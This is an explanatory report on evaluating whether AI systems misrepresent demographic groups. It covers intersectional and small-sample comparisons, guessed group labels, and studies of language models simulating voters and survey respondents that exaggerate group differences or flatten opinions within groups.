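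Small samples can also hide a problem. If a system makes no mistakes about 30 people, its true error rate for their group could still be almost 10%.

### Groups within groups

An evaluation that compares groups by one characteristic at a time can miss a disparity. Suppose a tagger mislabels 15% of Black women and white men, but only 5% of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the error rate is 10% for women, men, Black people and white people, so comparing by gender alone or by race alone would show no difference.

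The solution is to examine combinations of groups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five racial groups, eight age bands and two genders make 80 combinations. In the census data that Lum and colleagues used, some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one.

*meval* (2025), a software toolbox for such comparisons, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics to combine. It also calculates uncertainty with a method better suited to groups of 50 or fewer. A minimum size avoids meaningless results, but Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may marginalise them further. To keep readers from assuming that a missing result is good, an evaluator could instead list those groups as untested or, better, collect more data about them.

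### Missing and guessed group labels

Evaluators often do not know who belongs to which group. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) explains that privacy laws such as the GDPR restrict collecting data on race, religion and sexuality, and that company lawyers usually advise against collecting it unless the law requires it. Companies may also prefer not to know, since finding discrimination without a plan to fix it can expose them to lawsuits.

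There are three main ways to get demographic labels. People can state their own group, which is usually the most accurate but leaves many blanks because not everyone will answer. Paid annotators can assign labels from a photograph or text, which leaves fewer blanks but is less accurate, and some characteristics, such as sexuality, cannot be read from a face. Software can guess labels from other data, which is cheap and common but the most likely to be wrong.

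In the clinic example, the line errs on 4% of the 900 patients in group A and 30% of the 100 in group B. Suppose software guesses each patient's group and is wrong about a random 10% of each group. It then labels 180 patients as group B, half of whom are really in group A. The error rate is 17% for the patients labeled group B and 4.3% for everyone else. The measured gap is about 13 points, half the true 26, even though the guesses are 90% accurate.

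Guessing patients' groups can also exaggerate a gap. If the software guesses from voices, it may assign patients to group B because their speech is hard to recognise. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that guessed labels can seriously distort estimates of a disparity, and that the distortion depends heavily on whether errors in the labels correlate with errors in the system under test. It gives a method for recalculating the disparity under a range of assumed label accuracies, so that an evaluator can check whether the conclusion still holds.

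A guessed label can itself misrepresent a person. An evaluator who sorts patients by the sound of their names to find out whether the line treats them fairly may assign some of them an ethnicity they would reject. This is another reason why asking people is better. However, if the harm comes from how others see someone, labels from onlookers may be more relevant, because a viewer who looks down on a speaker for their apparent ethnicity does not know how the speaker identifies.

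### Errors in the ground truth

Evaluators normally treat the ground truth as correct, but the people who create it make mistakes, and they may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Suppose the clinic's transcribers are unfamiliar with group B's accent and write down the wrong answer for 10% of the group's patients. A line that recorded every patient correctly would then seem to have a 10% error rate for group B, while one trained to copy the transcribers' mistakes could get a perfect score.

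According to Barocas and colleagues, if no one can tell how large such mistakes are or whom they affect, the results are "meaningless" however carefully researchers designed the evaluation. The clinic could ask a sample of patients from each group what they had said, which would show how often the transcribers were wrong and about whom.

Accuracy is harder to measure when people disagree about the correct answer. People who stutter disagree about whether a transcript should keep their repetitions, and members of a culture disagree about what is typical of it. An evaluator can still score the output against each version of the answer and publish all the results. If a system scores badly against every version, the disagreement doesn't matter much. If the scores differ, readers can at least see how the choice of version affects them.

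### Why equal performance can mislead

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible model will generally perform differently for groups whose circumstances differ. Unequal accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model is badly made, even with perfect labels and plenty of data.

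Suppose a pollster knows only which group each person belongs to. If 90% of group A support a policy, guessing "supports" for all of them is right 90% of the time. If group B is evenly split, no method can be expected to do better than 50%. The pollster could make accuracy equal by guessing less accurately about group A, but that would help nobody in group B. More information about people in group B might improve the guesses about them, so the best possible accuracy, for a pollster or a model, depends on the information available.

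Equal accuracy can also hide poor guesses. If the pollster guesses correctly for half the people in each group, there is no disparity, but the guesses about group A are far less accurate than they could be.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled evaluation, which tests whether some other difference between the groups accounts for the disparity. Suppose the clinic's line makes mistakes in 5% of clear calls and 20% of noisy ones, whichever group the caller belongs to. If 10% of group A's calls and half of group B's are noisy, the error rate is 6.5% for group A and 12.5% for group B. The evaluator then reweights the calls from all patients so that noisy ones make up half the total, as they do in group B. The weighted error rate for all patients is 12.5%, the same as group B's, so noise explains the whole difference.

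This result is a reason for the clinic to work on noisy calls, but the disparity is still harmful. Group B has nearly twice as many errors in its records, so a doctor who reads them gets a less accurate picture of its patients. The software may also be at fault, since Pfohl and colleagues warn that the method cannot distinguish unavoidable errors from those of a poor model. A developer who had hardly trained the software on noisy calls would get the same reassuring result.

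They also tried the method on US census data. When a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the characteristics in the data explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, those characteristics generally did not, and giving the model people's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly every group. Developers often leave such information out to be fair, but this can make a model less accurate for the people they want to protect.

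These methods are unreliable if the data leave people out in a biased way. If group B patients with strong accents tend to hang up before answering, both the ordinary and the controlled comparison will miss them, unless the evaluator knows why they are missing and can allow for it.

### The measures in use

In their review, Rismani and colleagues collected 791 published measures, of which 104 concern representational harm and 53 concern quality-of-service harm. Most of the 104 are statistics about a model or its outputs, and none measures how people interact with those outputs. The reviewers classified each measure by the harm stated in its paper, because the same comparison of error rates can be used to measure several harms.

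Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed where to set a threshold. The reviewers found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to harm that users experienced. The review covers papers published up to August 2023, so it excludes newer work such as the 2026 subtitle experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, which directly tested how errors change viewers' opinions of a speaker.

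People who evaluate AI products seem to make little use of the published measures. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to test systems based on language models, mostly at large technology companies and AI start-ups. The interviewees knew of many public datasets, benchmarks and tools, but no more than two interviewees had used any given one. All 12 had decided against using some of these resources because they doubted that the resources measured the right thing or because the resources did not suit their product.

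Interviewees found basic faults in some benchmarks. One examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Others found wrongly labelled examples. Half the interviewees were uncomfortable using public test data at all, because a model's developer might have trained it on the answers. The score was also hard to interpret, and one interviewee asked, "when will this number become problematic?"

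Corvi and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a test measures stereotyping unless researchers specify what counts as stereotyping. Harvey and colleagues give the example of a test that detects negative stereotypes well but would fail under a definition that includes flattering ones. They recommend that researchers write down a precise definition before building a test, and publish typical scores so that users can compare their own.

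Better tests would solve only part of the problem. Some interviewees lacked the time to look for existing tools, could not send customers' data to outside software, or gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix. Several said they had little incentive to measure representational harms, especially compared with others such as quality-of-service harms.

These interviews cannot show how common such problems are. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 other practitioners and got only one interview, and they suspect that people who had run into difficulties were more willing to talk.

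## Language models standing in for voters

Surveys record how people say they voted, so simulated voters' answers can be checked against real ones. This makes simulated voters a good test of whether a system that is right about most people also describes the groups they belong to accurately. Simulated voters also matter in practice because campaigns want to question them and some researchers want them to vote.

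### Predicting votes and casting them

The most immediate use of simulated voters is polling. A campaign could test a message on thousands of them without contacting a real voter. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) interviews Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team wrote guidelines for political parties. Novelli thinks simulated focus groups are acceptable for internal brainstorming, but not for finding out how voters feel or deciding whether to enter an alliance. One reason is that language models imitate average behaviour well but unusual people badly. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that leaders will take their idea of the public from AI and then repeat it to the public as fact.

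Other proposals would have AI act for voters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) builds on César Hidalgo's 2018 idea of having software agents represent citizens on individual policies. Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who prefers one party's tax policy and another's school policy has to give one of them up. Citizens don't have time to study every policy, but an agent might be able to. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent as a political delegate.

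Gudiño-Rosero tested part of this idea with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies drawn at random from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest more accurately than a simple rule that assumes everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side.

The other main argument for using language models to stand in for voters is low participation. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with company votes, because few small investors use the votes they have. When the fund manager Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, 2% of those eligible signed up. Turnout is also low in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose and vote on projects for a city to fund. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst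 for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) reports that 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people took part in the Swiss city of Aarau in 2023.

An AI representative may misrepresent its voter. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) suggests that a proxy could check its guesses with its owner and learn how often it needs to ask. This would help with errors about one person if that person answers, but it would not help people who don't know that a pollster is simulating them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* objects that people get no further say in how their digital twins represent them.

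Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, make the more basic objection that there is no single collective will for a machine to discover, only more or less reasonable pictures of it. In their view, AI could help people discuss what they want, but its output should not be binding. Even in this limited role, the picture AI produces has to be accurate enough for people to recognise themselves in it.

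### One predicted vote per person

An October 2026 study by Qi and colleagues is the clearest evidence that a model can predict individual votes well and still misrepresent groups. They used the American National Election Studies, a survey that asks people how they voted. Their sample was everyone with a complete profile who reported voting for one of the two main presidential candidates: 3,793 people in 2012, 1,978 in 2016 and 5,141 in 2020.

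Each profile gave a person's race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. For example, a profile might describe a 40-year-old liberal white woman with a high school education who always follows politics. The profiles left out party identification, which would have made the task much easier. The researchers gave each profile to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and asked each model to name one candidate. They randomized the order of the candidates.

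They then compared each predicted vote with the person's reported vote, and each group's predicted Democratic share with its reported share. They called a group misrepresented if the 95% confidence interval for its signed error excluded zero.

For 2020, Claude predicted 84.8% of votes correctly and Llama 85.8%. Their estimates of the overall Democratic share were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. But both models put the Democratic share of Native American voters about 14 points too high. Their estimates for Black voters were within 1 point, so an evaluator who compared only Black and white voters would have missed the group with the largest error.

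The Native American figure is also the least certain, because it is based on only 89 people. The 13.5-point error amounts to 12 extra Democratic votes. There were too few Native American respondents in 2012 and 2016 to see whether the same error occurred then. Errors for other racial groups varied between elections.

The errors for gender and education were more consistent. The table shows the errors in points, where a minus sign means the model portrayed the group as less Democratic than its members reported being.

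| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, Claude | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Men, Llama | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| Women, Claude | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High school or less, Claude | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
| High school or less, Llama | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

The models correctly showed men voting less Democratic than women, but they exaggerated the gender gap by a factor of 2.3 to 3.6. The study's figures imply that the gap among the 2020 respondents was about 5.5 points, while in Claude's answers it was nearly 20. A Democratic campaign that relied on those answers might ignore men it could have persuaded.

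### Three tests of the cause

Random variation does not explain the errors. Qi and colleagues ran every profile five times and took the majority answer. Claude almost always gave the same answer each time, and Llama did so for 84% to 90% of people. The largest error for any racial group did not differ significantly between one run and five.

The second test gave the models only one fact about a voter, such as "woman", and asked for a prediction 20 times. For each group, Claude chose the same candidate all 20 times. Given only gender, it predicted that all women would vote for one candidate and all men for the other, a gap 18 times the real one. Llama's answers varied more, but its gender gap was still nearly 12 times the real one. Llama also gave no prediction for half of the gender-only profiles, mostly those of men.

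Predicting the likelier candidate for each person can make a divided group look unanimous, so these predictions are not in themselves a sign of prejudice. It would be a sign of prejudice if the models relied too much on a label even when they had the rest of the profile.

To measure this, the researchers used what they call gap amplification. For two groups, it is:

gap amplification = simulated difference between the groups / real difference between the groups

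An amplification of 1 means that the simulated difference is the right size. For more than two groups, amplification is the slope of the best-fitting line when the simulated shares are plotted against the real ones, with larger groups given more weight. With full profiles, amplification in 2020 was close to 1 for race in both models. For gender, it was 3.6 for Claude and 2.3 for Llama. For education, it was 1.3 for Claude and 1.1 for Llama, though Llama's result could have been due to chance.

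The third test removed one field from the full profiles for 2020. The table gives the errors, in points, before and after the removal. An asterisk marks a change larger than chance would explain.

| Field removed | Claude, largest group error | Claude, average group error | Llama, largest group error | Llama, average group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.7 → 6.2* | 7.1 → 5.4* | 4.9 → 3.8* | 3.8 → 2.3 |
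| Education | 10.9 → 3.9* | 4.8 → 2.1* | 6.3 → 7.2 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Race | 12.4 → 18.5 | 4.3 → 6.1* | 13.6 → 12.4 | 4.9 → 6.9* |

Removing gender from the profiles made both models' portrayals of men and women more accurate. Claude's simulated gender gap fell from 3.6 times the real one to 1.3 times. Without the gender label, the model receives the same input for a man and a woman whose profiles are otherwise identical, so the remaining gap must come from other fields, such as ideology. Those fields alone produced a gap slightly larger than the real one, and adding gender seems to have counted the difference again.

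Removing race, by contrast, lowered Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low. The other fields evidently did not capture why Black and white voters with similar profiles vote differently. A developer who deleted every sensitive field to make the model fairer would therefore have corrected its estimate for men but made its estimate for Black voters much less accurate.

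None of this was visible in the accuracy scores. Removing a field never lowered accuracy by more than half a point, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

These results suggest keeping race and dropping gender, and perhaps education, at least for Claude. But Qi and colleagues removed only one field at a time, so they have not tested dropping gender and education together. They also used only the 2020 election, so they have not shown that a choice based on one election would work for the next.

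### Shuffling the labels

The researchers also split each racial group by gender, and Claude's largest error rose in every election. In the 2012 election, it went from 5.1 to 13.9 points. Some increase is inevitable when an evaluator compares more groups with fewer people in each.

To find out how much of the increase was noise, they randomly shuffled the labels "man" and "woman" within each racial group, leaving each person's race, reported vote and predicted vote unchanged. They recalculated the largest error and repeated the process 1,000 times. If gender had nothing to do with the errors, the real labels should give a result similar to the shuffled ones.

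In the 2012 result, for example, Claude's largest error was for white men, whom it portrayed as 13.9 points less Democratic than they were. The error for white voters as a whole was only 5.1 points in the same direction, so white women came out about 3.5 points too Democratic. Shuffling mixes white men and women together, so the errors for both halves of this large group end up near 5 points. Only 1% of the shuffles produced a largest error as big as the real one, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

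In 2020, Claude's largest error was 14.3 points, for 42 Native American women. All 1,000 shuffles produced an error at least that large, because no smaller one was possible. Claude had 12 surplus Democratic votes among 42 women and 47 men. Putting six in each group gives an error of 14.3 points (6/42) for the group of 42, and any other split gives one of the groups a larger error. The result therefore can't be used to judge whether gender mattered.

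The real labels gave a larger error than chance would explain in 2012 and 2016 for Claude, but only in 2016 for Llama. Qi and colleagues therefore do not claim that looking at smaller subgroups reveals additional misrepresentation. They do point out that, in several comparisons, the models portrayed Hispanic men and Hispanic voters with at most a high school education as 15 to 22 points less Democratic than those voters reported being.

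### Attempts to correct the predictions

The simplest remedy they tried was to change how the five runs were combined. They counted a person predicted as Democratic in three of the five runs as 0.6 of a Democratic vote, instead of taking the majority answer. This keeps a narrow majority from counting as a full vote, and they prove that a group's error then can't exceed the average error of the separate runs. That guarantee helps little when every run makes the same mistake. No group's error changed by more than about 1.5 points.

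Next, they added a fairness instruction to consider individual factors such as ideology and to "avoid systematically under-representing the voting preferences of the respondent's racial or ethnic community". In a longer version, they put the individual factors and the community's preferences in separate blocks and told the model not to let the second override the first. The table shows the largest group errors, in points, for the two cases where the instructions made the most difference.

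| Model, election and instruction | Accuracy | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2020, none | 84.7% | 12.4 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Claude 2020, short | 85.0% | 25.8 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude 2020, two blocks | 84.8% | 13.5 | 11.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 2012, none | 78.6% | 10.6 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2012, short | 79.9% | 10.0 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2012, two blocks | 75.7% | 7.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

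The short instruction more than doubled Claude's error for Native American voters, from a surplus of 11 Democratic votes among 89 people to a surplus of 23. For 2012, it raised the error for Asian and Pacific Islander voters from 4 points to 14. Claude had already portrayed both groups as too Democratic without the instruction. The wording implies that members of a racial group share a voting preference, and it probably led the model to rely even more on the group label. Accuracy rose slightly, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have thought the instruction harmless.

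Llama's simulated voters for 2012 were too Republican overall, and the two-block instruction appeared to succeed mostly because it moved all of them towards the Democrats. Men and less-educated voters still came out too Republican. In 2020, when Llama had no such overall bias, neither instruction significantly changed any of its largest errors.

The last remedy changed Llama's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads a profile. Qi and colleagues recorded the activations for 100 white voters and 100 Black, Hispanic or Asian voters, found the main direction in which the two sets differed, and added a small amount of that direction to every voter's activations. This shifted 315 votes to the Democrat and 52 to the Republican. The overall error rose from 1.4 points to 6.6, and the largest gender error nearly doubled.

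This failure is not surprising, because the added numbers represented a difference between racial groups and were applied to everyone, including white voters. The researchers suggest comparing correctly and incorrectly predicted voters within a group instead, which would at least target the errors. All of their instructions and adjustments also concerned race, although the most consistent errors were about gender and education. The study shows that several obvious remedies don't work, but leaves open whether one that targeted the errors more directly would.

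### How far the results extend

The study covers two models, one country and one series of surveys. It leaves out people who voted for smaller parties and people who did not vote, although non-voters are one of the main reasons for wanting AI representatives. The researchers did not weight the figures to match the electorate, so they describe only the people who answered the survey. Each profile had only six fields, which gave the models much less information than an agent trained on someone's own past choices would have, as in the Brazilian experiment.

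The ground truth is self-reported votes, which are sometimes wrong. Nuttycombe and Foley, in *Total Recall Bias*, find that a disproportionate number of Donald Trump's 2024 voters no longer say they supported him, and that these people are mostly younger, non-white or irregular voters. If misreporting is more common in some groups, part of the error measured for those groups may come from the respondents rather than from the model. This could matter for the smaller errors, but it is a poor explanation for the largest ones, because it would require a net one in ten men to have falsely claimed a Democratic vote in 2020.

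A more serious problem is that the models' training data may include the results they are being tested on, since newspapers and pollsters published how each group voted in these elections. A model that is nearly perfect on Black voters may partly be reproducing a published number, so its errors could be larger in a new election.

Two tests on the 2026 midterm elections avoid this problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* used a version of GPT-6 to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, five weeks before the vote. The typical error in the margin between the parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it fixed its predictions before the election.

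The simulated Senate voters were too Republican by 5.7 points on average. By contrast, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, gave simulated House voters biographies, memories and news to read, and found a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. The contests and benchmarks differ, but the results suggest that the direction of the error depends on how researchers build the voters.

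Verasight also found that its simulated voters understated the differences between groups, whereas Qi and colleagues found that theirs exaggerated them. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also reports exaggerated differences, in opinion surveys. A pollster therefore cannot use the errors measured in one simulation to correct another.

### Voting methods that tolerate wrong ballots

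*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024), an earlier paper that shares two of its three authors with the voter study, is more hopeful. It found that some ways of counting votes produce much the same winners even when AI representatives fill in many ballots wrongly.

Researchers compared how real and simulated ballots ranked each pair of options, such as whether both preferred a playground to a bike rack. The preferences matched in 84.5% of cases for US presidential elections with two candidates, 28% for a survey of Aarau residents about five hypothetical projects, and 5.7% for the city's real vote on 33 projects.

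The winners matched much better than the ballots, especially under a method called equal shares, which Aarau used. The usual method funds projects in order of popularity, skipping any the city can no longer afford. Equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, and a project wins only if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. Aarau had 50,000 francs and 1,703 voters, so each voter's share was about 29 francs. A project costing 3% of the budget needs the support of about 3% of voters, if they have not already spent their shares on other projects.

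This makes it hard for errors in the simulated ballots to stop a cheap project from winning. Suppose a 1,500-franc project needs 52 supporters and has 300. It still wins if the simulated ballots miss half of them. Under the usual method, two expensive projects may compete for the same money with 700 and 690 votes, and a few wrong ballots can reverse the result.

On average, the winners under equal shares and a similar method, Phragmén's rule, were 69.9% consistent with those from real ballots. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 31.6% higher than under the usual method. Part of the advantage comes from having more winners. Equal shares funded 17 of Aarau's 33 projects, while the usual method would have funded seven. About half of 17 randomly drawn winners would be correct, compared with about a fifth of seven. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, equal shares was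 still ahead by 22.8%.

This is compatible with the errors in the voter study, because Majumdar and colleagues asked whether the same projects win, while Qi and colleagues asked whether each group's simulated votes resemble its real votes. In Claude's simulated 2016 election, the errors for men and women cancelled out, so the simulation would have served an official who needed only the total but misled anyone who wanted to know what men or women thought.

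Qi and colleagues add that counting many votes evens out random mistakes, but not mistakes that lean the same way across a group. Pournaras calls fair voting methods a safeguard against AI errors, but that is too strong for mistakes of the second kind. Suppose AI representatives consistently vote for playgrounds on behalf of elderly residents who want a minibus. Equal shares would then spend those residents' full share of the budget on playgrounds. This example is invented, but in Aarau, support for projects that help the elderly was one of the traits that predicted a mismatch between a person's real and simulated ballots.

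Majumdar and colleagues also tested whether AI could make up for absent voters. They removed the ballots of people who seemed likely to abstain, judging by their digital skills, political engagement or trust in institutions, and replaced some of them with simulated ballots. They measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovery = (consistency with AI representatives − consistency without them) / (1 − consistency without them)

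If absences cut consistency with the full vote from 100% to 80% and representatives raise it to 90%, the representatives recover half of the loss. When the same share of people was replaced, representatives recovered up to 50% more if those people had little political engagement than if they were chosen at random.

However, the "absent" voters in this test had all voted, and had filled in surveys before and after voting. Their real ballots provided the comparison for the simulated ones, which would have been considerably worse without the voters' stated project preferences. Someone who never votes is unlikely to supply either. Verasight's simulated voters did particularly badly at representing people who had not voted in 2024, so a result from 252 Aarau residents who did vote may be a poor guide to how well AI would represent non-voters.

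## How simulated groups are shifted, exaggerated and flattened

A choice between two candidates reveals little about how much a group's members disagree with each other or how they talk about themselves. Opinion surveys reveal more, because they ask people to place themselves on a scale or to answer in their own words. They also give a simulation more ways to misrepresent a group:

- Shift. The group's average answer is wrong. The measure is the simulated average minus the real one, which for a yes-or-no question is the signed group error.
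- Exaggeration. The group differs too much from other groups. The measure is the simulated difference divided by the real one, as in the voter study. A result above 1 means exaggeration, a result between 0 and 1 means that the simulation shrinks the difference, and a negative result means that it reverses it.
- Flattening. The group's members are too much alike. Evaluators compare the spread of simulated and real answers within the group, or count how many different answers each contains.
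- An outsider's voice. The answers resemble other people's idea of the group. To detect this, researchers need answers from members and imitations by non-members, so that they can measure which of the two the simulated answers are closer to.

### Loneliness and age

In a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults under 35 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over, although many people associate loneliness with old age. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, tested whether three language models would reproduce the survey's age pattern. They asked each model to answer the survey's three questions as a person of a given age group and country, and also to estimate directly how loneliness scores are distributed in that age group. The scores run from 3 to 9, and the table gives the averages for France.

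| | Aged 18–34 | Aged 65+ | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 5.05 | 4.06 | −1.00 |
| Mistral Small 4, playing a person | 5.09 | 6.02 | +0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, playing a person | 5.43 | 5.19 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, playing a person | 4.34 | 3.40 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, estimating the distribution | 4.95 | 3.99 | −0.95 |

Mistral was almost exactly right about young adults, but it overstated older people's loneliness so much that the difference between the age groups reversed. Both Mistral and GPT-5.6 Terra also reversed the difference in Italy and Poland. DeepSeek got the difference in France nearly right only because it understated both groups' loneliness by about 0.7 points, so an evaluator who checked only the difference would have missed that both averages were too low. DeepSeek's figures for older people are also less reliable because more of its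 answers were unusable.

The stereotype of the lonely pensioner would explain Mistral's error, but Li and colleagues say their experiment cannot establish the cause. Lack of knowledge does not explain Terra's errors. The last row of the table shows that when Terra estimated the distribution instead of playing a person, it was within about 0.1 points for both age groups. Direct estimates also gave a more accurate age difference than role-play for both Mistral and Terra in all four countries. The survey is older than the models, so Terra may have seen its results in training, but if it did, its role-play answers did not reflect them.

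It is hard to predict which groups a model will misrepresent. *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) found that the models it tested were strongly biased on each topic, but the direction of the bias changed arbitrarily from one topic to the next. The models' answers also varied too little. The paper calls this pattern machine bias. Critics had often expected models to favour the views of particular social groups instead.

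In *Population Fidelity* (2026), da Silva, Lukk and colleagues reproduced these results and extended the analysis to newer models. Their account helps explain why the favoured group keeps changing. A model affected by machine bias gives much the same answer whoever it is playing, so its error for a group depends mostly on how far that group's real answers are from the model's usual one. If a model answers "quite happy" for nearly everyone, it will be accurate for groups that really are quite happy and inaccurate for miserable ones. The usual answer varies by question and by model, so the group that a model represents most accurately varies too.

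### Answers that sound like outsiders

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) is the most direct test of whether models simulating a group answer like its members or like outsiders imagining them. The researchers recruited 3,200 people in the US and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, a combination of the two, age or disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four language models to "speak from the perspective of" someone with each identity and collected 100 answers to each question.

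Most of the questions were open-ended. One asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Some asked for political opinions on topics where the groups differ most, and others asked participants to judge whether messages were offensive or to rewrite something more positively.

Before comparing the answers, the researchers removed words that named the identity, such as "woman". One of their six measures used software that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They found the group member's answer and the outsider's imitation that were closest to the model's answer, and tested which was nearer on average. With four models and six measures, each identity had 24 comparisons on the question about life in America and 48 on the two political questions. The table shows how often the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations.

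| Identity given to the model | Life in America (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On political opinions, the models also sounded more like outsiders when they played women (26 of 48) or members of Generation Z (27 of 48). These are modest majorities, and the six measures are not independent because they all use the same answers. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision stand out because the result holds for both kinds of question. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge or rewrite a message.

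When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". Eyesight has little to do with immigration policy, but the prompt's only other detail about the speaker was that they lived in America. The answer reflects what a sighted person might imagine someone with impaired vision would say.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson connect this to a long history of other people speaking for disabled people. Carers and relatives of autistic people, for example, have often argued for medical treatment, while many autistic people would rather have better accommodation and less stigma. A simulated survey could likewise present outsiders' views as those of disabled people, and readers would have no reason to suspect it.

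### Why models might do this

They attribute the outsider's voice to how seldom people say who they are when they write online. A blind person who reviews a restaurant may never mention being blind. Text that does contain the words "blind person" is often about blind people and may well be written by somebody else. A model that learns what follows those words therefore learns partly from outsiders. White people rarely mention their own race, which could explain why the models also sounded like outsiders when describing white people's lives.

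The researchers tested a remedy based on this explanation. Text often appears with its author's name, so a model given a name such as "Darnell Pierre" might draw on text by Black men, rather than the text about them that the label "Black man" leads it to. Using names often brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups had written, but a gap remained, and Llama 2's answers for Black men did not get closer. Names helped less for white men and women. They cannot help for non-binary people or people with impaired vision, the groups with the most consistent problem, because a name does not reveal either trait.

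The same study found flattening in all four models, which gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When simulating non-binary people, the models repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of others ignoring their pronouns. Real participants described more complicated situations. One wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

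Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because cross-entropy, the standard penalty in such training, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of texts continue one way and 30% another, a model that gives those continuations probabilities of 70% and 30% gets a lower penalty than one that always predicts the first. Such training should therefore preserve minority answers, at least where the model can learn the frequencies accurately.

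The later training that turns a text predictor into an agreeable assistant may matter more. The researchers suspect it made the two GPT models especially flat. But it cannot be the only cause, because another of their models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data without the usual moralising answers, and its answers still varied less than people's.

Another possible remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the default of 1, GPT-4's answers were much less varied than people's. At 1.4, its word choice became as varied as theirs, but only because it had started to produce nonsense. Its answers were still less varied than people's on the three other measures.

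The researchers ran these models in July and August 2023, so the exact figures do not describe current ones. Researchers still find flattening in newer models. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked three models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 3, to play 100 people from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. On half of the questions, the models expressed a single view whatever the person's background. For instance, they consistently supported letting governments use video surveillance in public places.

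There is less recent evidence on whether models still sound like outsiders. Most later tests use multiple-choice questions, which do not show how a model sounds when it writes as a member of a group. A new test would need open-ended answers from members of each group and from other people imitating them, which would be expensive. The researchers' proposed cause remains, since most online text still does not identify its author's background, but developers now do much more training after the initial stage.

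### When identity explains too much

Researchers can measure how closely people's opinions follow their identity with η² (eta-squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It is 0 if all groups have the same average answer, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real people's survey answers with answers simulated by Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models. It used ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. One US question asked whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman looks after the home. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real people's answers, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For a question about confidence in banks, the figures were about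 1.5% for real people and up to 67% for the models.

Chen and colleagues checked whether each simulation identified the group most inclined towards an attitude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Such errors could mislead companies that use simulated customers to decide whom to target. On one question about government responsibility, the gap between people with different levels of education was less than 5 points among real people but 74 points among simulated people.

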